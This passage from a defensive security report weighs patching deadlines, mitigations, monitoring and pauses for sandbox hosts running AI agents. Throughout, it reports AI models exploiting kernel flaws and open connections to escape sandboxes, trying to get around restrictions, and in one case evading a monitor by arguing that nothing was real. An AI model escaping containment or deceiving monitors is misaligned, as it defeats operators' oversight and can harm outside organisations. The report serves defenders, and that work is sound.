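The engineer at Trail of Bits concludes that a distribution with rapid updates is now "a requirement". The n-day experiments support this, since models produced working exploits within hours of a fix becoming public. The arithmetic for a large fleet also supports it, since cutting the deadline from 30 days to three reduces dangerous runs by more than 90%.

One objection to patching at once is that operators cannot install a patch before it is released. In the Trail of Bits test, an operator with a one-hour deadline would still have been waiting for the distribution to release one. Another objection is the risk of a faulty or malicious update. And with hundreds of kernel flaws announced at a time, patching at once could mean restarting hosts almost every day.

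These objections are serious for a company's whole network but much less so for the few programs that form a sandbox boundary, especially if the operator can easily replace the hosts. The missing packages are a reason to choose a distribution that releases fixes faster, or to pause the riskiest agents, but not to leave available fixes uninstalled.

### The flaws that nobody knows about

Others consider patching secondary because an agent that can find new flaws does not need old ones. The OpenAI incident is their best evidence. OpenAI's automated system later found 948 Linux flaws, which suggests that there are many new flaws to find.

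Whether they are right depends on how much easier a known flaw is to exploit. Suppose the operator with 10,000 runs a day also faces a risk from unknown flaws throughout a 90-day period. If the chance of a successful attempt through unknown flaws is also one in a million per run, patching is secondary, because cutting the deadline for the known flaw from 90 days to three lowers the total risk only from 83% to 60%. If unknown flaws are ten times harder to exploit, patching is decisive, because the same change lowers the total risk from 62% to 10%.

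The evidence suggests that known flaws are easier to exploit than unknown ones, at least for now. A model can use a fix to work out where to look. In the Trail of Bits test, the agent turned to unknown flaws only after the engineer had removed easier routes, and even then it partly relied on a flaw that the developers had already fixed. A fully current kernel would have blocked that route, although the agent might have found another.

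Patching known flaws is still worthwhile when unknown ones remain, because an agent can use whichever is easiest to exploit. The unknown flaws are a good reason to add further defences as well.

### Faults in the design

A third view is that the public incidents had more to do with badly designed sandboxes than with slow patching. Anthropic reviewed its recent internal tests and found no case in which a model reached outside resources by breaking through the boundary of a sandbox built with the company's own tools. It did find several configuration mistakes that models had used, though none led to a break-in elsewhere. In the four incidents with real victims, someone had left an internet connection open by mistake, so the models didn't have to break out and there was no flaw to patch.

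Anthropic admits that it had relied largely on a single layer of defence. OpenAI drew a similar lesson and now wants several independent controls for each thing it protects. Trail of Bits also tried Firecracker, which has far less code for an agent to attack than an ordinary virtual machine, and the agent did not escape in the time it had.

However, it froze the host through kernel flaws that the developers had already fixed. A simpler design leaves fewer flaws that matter, but somebody still has to patch them.

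Layers are also less independent than they look on a diagram. If an agent has a one-in-a-thousand chance of getting past each of two independent layers, its chance of getting past both is one in a million. But if both layers depend on the same host kernel, a single kernel flaw may let the agent past both, which puts the chance back near one in a thousand. Slow kernel patching then undoes much of the benefit of a good design.

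Design flaws are probably more to blame for the incidents so far than poor patching. That may be partly because the models didn't need to try anything harder than exploiting those flaws. Patching matters little while an easier route is open, but it starts to matter once the design flaws are fixed.

### How often agents try

The strongest argument for keeping longer deadlines is that customers' agents have safeguards and rarely attempt such attacks. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts, mostly from evaluations and training, and found nothing else as severe as the four incidents. All four happened in security tests with safeguards off, and the company considers such behaviour "unlikely to arise in ordinary use".

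The four incidents are hard to turn into a rate. They consisted of seven runs, or one in about 69 million of the transcripts searched, but most of those transcripts gave the model no comparable opportunity. An earlier search covered roughly 141,000 transcripts of security tests in which Claude might have had internet access, and it found six of the seven runs, or one in 23,500. If the first rate is used as p in the formula, an operator with 10,000 runs a day has a 30-day risk of 0.4%. If the second is used, the risk is close to 100%. The gap between these results shows how uncertain the risk is, and neither is a real estimate for a kernel flaw, because the models had an open connection and instructions to attack.

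Figures from everyday use are scarcer. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a summary of Anthropic's findings on Mythos Preview, reports that the company's monitoring detected attempts to get around restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of the model's responses. Most of these attempts are presumably far milder than an attack on a kernel. But an agent may give 100 responses in one run, and a rate of 0.01% would then mean an attempt in about one run in 100.

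OpenAI has measured the effect of safeguards more directly. In preliminary tests, its models' tendency to compromise other systems during ExploitGym fell to less than 1% of the earlier level when they ran with the instructions and software that customers get. If p also fell a hundredfold, that would reduce dangerous runs more than cutting the deadline from 90 days to three, which reduces them by a factor of about 45. An operator can do both, and the reductions multiply.

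In Anthropic's simulation of one incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, did so about 30% of the time. They acted only after stating, correctly, that the situation was simulated, so the rate in real conditions may be much lower. Anthropic also checked whether its safeguards would have stopped the three incidents it has studied in depth. The filters for attack requests would have blocked all three, but those that judge an autonomous agent's actions would have blocked two. A separate monitor missed the Mythos 5 incident because it accepted the model's reasoning that nothing was real.

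The argument from safeguards therefore holds for an operator who uses a supplier's model with its safeguards on, gives it short, solvable tasks, and watches what it does. It fails for an operator who tests models with the safeguards removed, so a patch schedule that relies on safeguards should change the day someone switches them off. The argument is also weak for an operator who runs a downloadable model, unless that operator adds safeguards and checks that they work.

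## Protecting a sandbox until the fix is installed

Even a fast operator sometimes has to wait for a fix, because the distribution has not packaged it or the hosts cannot restart yet. NIST's SP 800-40, *Guide to Enterprise Patch Management Planning* (Souppaya and Scarfone, 2022), is the standard American guidance on what to do meanwhile. It describes four responses to a flaw. An organisation can accept the risk, mitigate it, transfer part of it to someone else, or avoid it by removing the vulnerable software or machine.

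An operator who does nothing has accepted the risk. Insurance transfers some of the cost of a break-in but doesn't make one less likely. Taking the agents off the affected hosts avoids the risk, and most other interim measures mitigate it.

FedRAMP defines mitigation as reducing the risk from a flaw and remediation as eliminating the flaw. A fully mitigated flaw still exists, so the danger returns if someone reverses the setting that blocked it.

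Some of FedRAMP's deadlines for an internal sandbox host are much stricter than CISA's. If a flaw is likely to be exploited and could do the greatest harm, providers in the strictest class have one day to act, even when nobody can reach the flaw from the internet. The next two classes have four and eight days. A provider can meet these limits with a partial mitigation that lowers the flaw's harm rating, and then the longer limit for that rating applies. FedRAMP's *Vulnerability Evaluation and Reporting* (2026) added a rating of zero in October for flaws whose likely impact a provider has removed entirely.

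This is a reasonable system as long as the provider rates the harm with the agent in mind, and not only outside attackers.

CISA is less flexible. It treats the specific patch as the default remedy and tells agencies that have severe difficulty installing one to contact CISA, according to *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management*.

### Which flaws each measure covers

An operator can take measures against a specific flaw only after learning about it. General restrictions on the agent also help earlier, while the flaw is unknown or under embargo.

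| Measure | Unknown to defenders | Under embargo | Fix public, no package | Package not yet installed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Installing the package | No | No | No | Yes |
| Switching off the affected feature | Only if already off | Only if already off | Yes | Yes |
| Patching the running kernel | No | No | Sometimes | Often |
| Removing network access and credentials | Limits the damage | Limits the damage | Limits the damage | Limits the damage |
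| A boundary with less code | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly |
| Using each environment once | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly |
| Limiting run time | Partly | Partly | Until an exploit is public | Until an exploit is public |
| Watching for exploitation | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly |
| Pausing the workload | Only after a warning sign | Only after a warning sign | Yes | Yes |

An operator who relies on patching alone has no protection in the first three columns.

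### Switching off the faulty part

Copy Fail, a Linux kernel flaw, became public on 29 April 2026. It lets a program already on a machine gain higher privileges, so it is a flaw in the boundary of many container hosts. The faulty code is in an optional cryptography module that the kernel can load when needed. By the next day, Ubuntu's security team had released an ordinary package update that switches the module off, according to Stanescu (2026) in *Fixes available for CVE-2026-31431 (Copy Fail)*.

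Hyperstack, a cloud provider, told customers to switch the module off immediately on all their Linux virtual machines while it prepared new images. This needed no restart, and Hyperstack considered it safe for working systems. SecPod, a security company, says the effect on normal operation is "near zero" because common disk encryption and remote login software do not use the module. It also says all the major distributions released patches within 72 hours. Switching the module off therefore protected machines for up to three days before a patch was available, and then until they could restart.

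The University of Tartu warns its users that the measure works only where the distribution ships the module as a separate file. If the module is built into the kernel, the instructions have no effect and produce no error, so an operator has to test whether the feature is off. For container clusters, Red Hat's *Mitigating 'Copy Fail' Vulnerability (CVE-2026-31431) using Advanced Cluster Management Governance Policy* offers a choice between a kernel start-up option and a small program on each machine that blocks access to the faulty functions.

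Some versions of the measure also need a restart, such as the start-up setting CloudLinux offered to customers who could not update their kernels. Such a setting is useful before a package with the fix exists, but after that, an operator who can restart the host may as well install the fix.

Running hosts and new ones must be protected separately. Latitude.sh's *CVE-2026-31431 (CopyFail) mitigation applied to server images* said that new servers were protected automatically, but customers had to switch the module off by hand on older ones. FedRAMP tells providers not to start new machines that contain a flaw from the KEV catalog.

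Each such measure covers one flaw, so the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Remediation Guide* needed separate steps for Dirty Frag, a later kernel flaw. Souppaya and Scarfone recommend removing unneeded features before anyone finds a flaw in them. An operator who had removed the cryptography module in 2025 would have been safe from Copy Fail before anyone announced it.

Most of the work is finding out which features the agents' tasks need. If the operator removes a feature they need, tasks fail, and an agent that can't finish a task is more likely to look for a way around the restriction.

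### Patching a running kernel

Live patching is most useful when a package is available but a restart would interrupt agents during long tasks. For Copy Fail, CloudLinux listed live patches from its KernelCare service alongside its kernel updates.

A live patch only works on the exact kernel it was written for, so an operator who builds a custom kernel may not get one. Some fixes also change too much of the kernel to apply live. A live patch adds new code to a running kernel, so a mistake can crash every sandbox on the host. It makes sense to try the patch on a few hosts first.

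A live patch may leave the kernel's version number unchanged, so an operator has to record live patches separately from the version. Otherwise a scanner may report a flaw that has already been fixed, or staff may assume that a live patch covers a flaw when it doesn't.

### Network access and credentials

An agent that takes over its host can use any network connections and passwords it finds there. Removing them can keep an escape from leading to a break-in at another organisation, though it does not prevent the escape itself. Removing network connections also cuts the agent off from services it might attack directly, such as a package mirror.

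The restrictions must be enforced outside the host. The host's kernel controls a firewall that runs on the host, so an agent that takes over the kernel can switch the firewall off. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* describes two separate layers of network isolation for high-risk work, one at the sandbox and one in the wider cluster. OpenAI is also adding controls to prevent a compromised service from changing its own network limits.

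Credentials on the host also need protection. An agent that controls the host can use any key stored there, such as one to the company's cloud account, even if its own sandbox holds no passwords. Keys that expire after an hour and open only one service reduce the damage, whether the flaw is old or new.

These protections limit what agents can do. Without a network, an agent can't install a missing package or read the current documentation. OpenAI now limits its high-risk research work to a service that supplies cached internet content. In July, OpenAI wrote that it was applying strict controls while flaws were being patched, "at the cost of research velocity".

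These restrictions also don't protect the other sandboxes on the same host. If customers share a host, one customer's agent could still access another customer's data without using the network.

### A boundary with less code

Souppaya and Scarfone advise organisations to choose platforms that are likely to have fewer flaws, such as a small container instead of a larger operating system. This helps reduce the number of programs to patch. But for an agent, even a very small container usually leaves the host's whole kernel as the boundary, so a microVM or gVisor is often the better choice.

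OpenAI now requires virtual machines for high-risk or untrusted code written by its models. Virtual machines use more memory and may start more slowly than containers. Moving a large service to a different kind of sandbox can take weeks, so an operator can switch on the day of an announcement only if both kinds are already running.

A smaller sandbox boundary has fewer flaws that matter, known or unknown, but it still needs patches, as Trail of Bits' test of Firecracker showed. Moving agents from containers to virtual machines would be a mistake if the new flaw were in the hypervisor, so an operator who can choose between the two should first check which one contains the flaw.

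### Fresh environments and short runs

If the operator creates a new sandbox for each task and deletes it afterwards, an agent can't build on files that an earlier agent left behind, such as a half-finished exploit. However, each task takes longer to start, and each agent has to download the same packages again.

Deleting the sandbox doesn't help if an agent has already changed the host, so operators need to replace the hosts regularly too. Agents may also pass information on through a shared package mirror or file store. Emptying these between tasks makes them less useful, but operators can at least stop agents from writing to them.

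Replacing a sandbox with a fresh one can also destroy evidence. According to Inside Privacy, CISA tells agencies in its guidance to coordinate containment with evidence collection, so that they do not destroy evidence too early or alert the intruder. An operator should therefore send logs to another system as they are written, and be able to freeze a suspicious sandbox instead of deleting it.

A time limit on each run reduces the chance that an agent develops an exploit, since developing one took the best models hours in most experiments. Thirty minutes would be enough for many office tasks, but longer tasks would fail or have to be split. The limit also achieves little if the agent can save its notes and continue in the next run.

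Daniel Alabi of the University of Illinois suggests a more flexible approach. He thinks OpenAI's mistake in July was to judge the model's intent only once, at the start of the test. Ramesh (2026) reports in *When the sandbox won't hold* that Alabi wants a new assessment each time a long-running agent gains capabilities, including of whether the task should continue. This would allow useful tasks that take days, but a person or program would have to notice each new capability.

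### Watching for exploitation

Monitoring can detect an attack that uses an unknown flaw, because it looks for suspicious behaviour and doesn't depend on the flaw having a CVE number. OpenAI is installing sensors on its hosts to detect programs that gain unexpected privileges. It is also adding decoys, which are useful because an agent doing an ordinary task has no reason to touch them. A second kind of monitor checks the model's written reasoning and commands.

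OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes after concerning activity surfaces. For the most severe alerts, OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that staff are expected to pause the work unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false. If both targets are met, an agent could continue for up to an hour. That is probably soon enough to interrupt an agent still developing an exploit, but far too late for one that already has a working exploit.

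The new rule is useful because work pauses when staff are uncertain. In June, staff let a test continue after an alert. The drawbacks are that false alarms will stop useful work and someone has to be on call at night.

Monitoring also depends on records that the agent can't change. If the logs stay on the host, an agent that controls the host may be able to alter them. No monitor detects everything, so a week without alerts is weak evidence that the agent didn't exploit the unpatched flaw.

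### Pausing the workload

Pausing the agents prevents them from using any flaw, known or unknown, while they are paused. It is also the most disruptive measure, because the operator gets no work from them.

A pause works best if the operator has prepared it. On 19 July, OpenAI's responders began stopping the test runs about five and a half hours after the first alert that day. OpenAI is now building tools to stop work across the company by type of agent or task, and a system that would end a test automatically if the people on call do not respond. An operator with a single group of hosts can use something much simpler, such as a tested command that stops new tasks and freezes current ones.

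Pausing an agent for a week and then resuming it on the same unpatched host only postpones the danger. A pause also can't undo anything the agent did earlier. So the operator needs to examine the earlier runs and decide in advance what has to happen before work restarts.

Souppaya and Scarfone consider it impractical to assess every new flaw from scratch. They advise organisations to group similar machines, write a plan for each group, and prepare several emergency measures that can be applied automatically. NIST's *Improving Enterprise Patching for General IT Systems* demonstrates tools for this, including ones that isolate machines instead of patching them. It is sensible to group sandbox hosts by what their agents do as well as by the software the hosts run.

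### A flaw announced on day 0

Suppose the Linux kernel developers announce a flaw that may let a program escape its container. The fix is in the public source code. A setting blocks the only known way to reach the faulty code, but nobody has ruled out others. The distribution's package arrives on day 6, and the operator rebuilds the host image on day 7.

The operator runs two workloads on separate hosts. One is an office agent that fills in spreadsheets and drafts letters. It does 2,000 short tasks a day with the supplier's safeguards on. The other is a new model that staff are testing for its ability to attack software. It does 50 runs a day, each lasting many hours, with its safeguards off.

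| Day | Office agent | Model under test |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Try the setting on one host, then apply it to all. Close unneeded network connections and limit tasks to 30 minutes. | Stop new runs and freeze current ones. Save the logs and the contents of memory, and look for signs of an escape. |
| 1 | Check the setting on every host and add it to the current image. | Stay paused. Examine earlier runs, back to the day the fix entered the public source code. |
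| 2 to 5 | Keep working. Pause if someone publishes an exploit or finds a second way to reach the flaw. | Stay paused, but continue tests in which the model only answers questions and has no tools. |
| 6 | Install the package on a few hosts and run ordinary tasks on them for some hours. | Stay paused. |
| 7 | Rebuild the image and replace the hosts in batches. | Start new hosts from the rebuilt image, confirm which kernel they are running, and resume. |

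The few hours of testing on day 6 follow the advice of Souppaya and Scarfone, who think that even an emergency patch should usually go to a few machines first. They also want a date for removing the temporary setting, but here the operator may decide to keep it if no task needs the feature.

Staff should discuss the response on a channel the agents cannot read. CISA's guidance advises agencies to set up communications that do not rely on systems an intruder may have compromised. A company has another good reason to do so if an office agent has access to its mail.

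### When a pause is worth its cost

The model under test is supposed to look for ways to exploit software, has no safeguards, and works for long enough to develop an exploit. The temporary setting also may not block every way to reach the flaw. Together, these make a strong case for pausing the test.

As an invented example, suppose a week's pause costs $200,000 for either workload, and an escape that reached other people's systems would cost $20 million. Pausing then makes financial sense if it lowers the chance of such an escape by more than one percentage point.

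The model under test would have 350 runs in a week. If the runs are independent, a one in 35,000 chance of escape per run gives about a 1% chance of at least one escape that week. It would be hard to justify confidence that the chance per run is lower than that for a model that has been told to attack software and has hours to work and a known flaw it could exploit.

The office agent would run 14,000 times in the week. Suppose each run has a one-in-a-million chance of escape without the setting. The chance of at least one escape is then about 1.4%, and the expected loss is about $280,000, so a pause would be cheaper. If the setting prevents nine out of ten escapes, the expected loss falls to about $28,000 and the agent should keep working. Because this decision depends on the setting, the operator has to check the setting on every host on day 1.

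Nobody can measure these chances accurately, and copies of one model are not really independent. But the comparison helps an operator see which assumption matters most. For the model under test, a pause is the better choice even under quite optimistic assumptions.

If the setting removed the faulty code altogether, a pause of a few hours to confirm that the setting worked would be enough for this particular flaw. The operator could also move the tests to hosts whose boundary does not contain the flaw, provided those hosts are at least as well isolated.

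Kernel developers announce so many flaws that an operator who paused for every one would never finish a test. A practical rule is to pause high-risk tests when a flaw is reachable from inside the sandbox, may give the agent control of the host, and has no mitigation that the operator can verify. When staff cannot tell whether a flaw meets these conditions, they can pause for a few hours while they find out.

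### What AI developers have promised

OpenAI has made the most detailed public commitments on this subject, following the July incident. It is developing tools that use its own models to test its research environments regularly, to find and fix weaknesses before anyone exploits them. The tests are meant to cover software components, supporting services and configuration. OpenAI expects this to make its security checks faster, more frequent and broader.

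Neither its August post nor its technical report sets a deadline in days for fixing a sandbox flaw. The 30-minute limits apply to alerts and pauses. No other AI developer appears to have published such a deadline for its sandboxes. A developer that sells a certified cloud service to the US government must follow FedRAMP's limits for that service, but these don't automatically cover its internal tests.

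From January 2027, Anthropic will set a 30-day disclosure deadline for other software makers, but this does not commit Anthropic to installing the resulting fixes on its own hosts within any set time.

Keeping a workload stopped until the sandbox is fixed is safer than letting it run until the patch deadline. After the incident, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, on its latest models intended for release. On 26 August, its largest planned training run was still on hold, and some other research work was slowly resuming under new controls. OpenAI says the pauses caused significant cost and delay.

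But OpenAI decided on that pause after a serious incident, and it has not published a rule for which unpatched flaws would lead to another pause. Outsiders also can't check a promise to fix flaws faster without knowing how long fixes take now. A commitment they could check would set a deadline for installing each fix, in hours or days after the source fix becomes public. It would also name the parts of the boundary it covers and require the developer to pause high-risk work if it misses the deadline.
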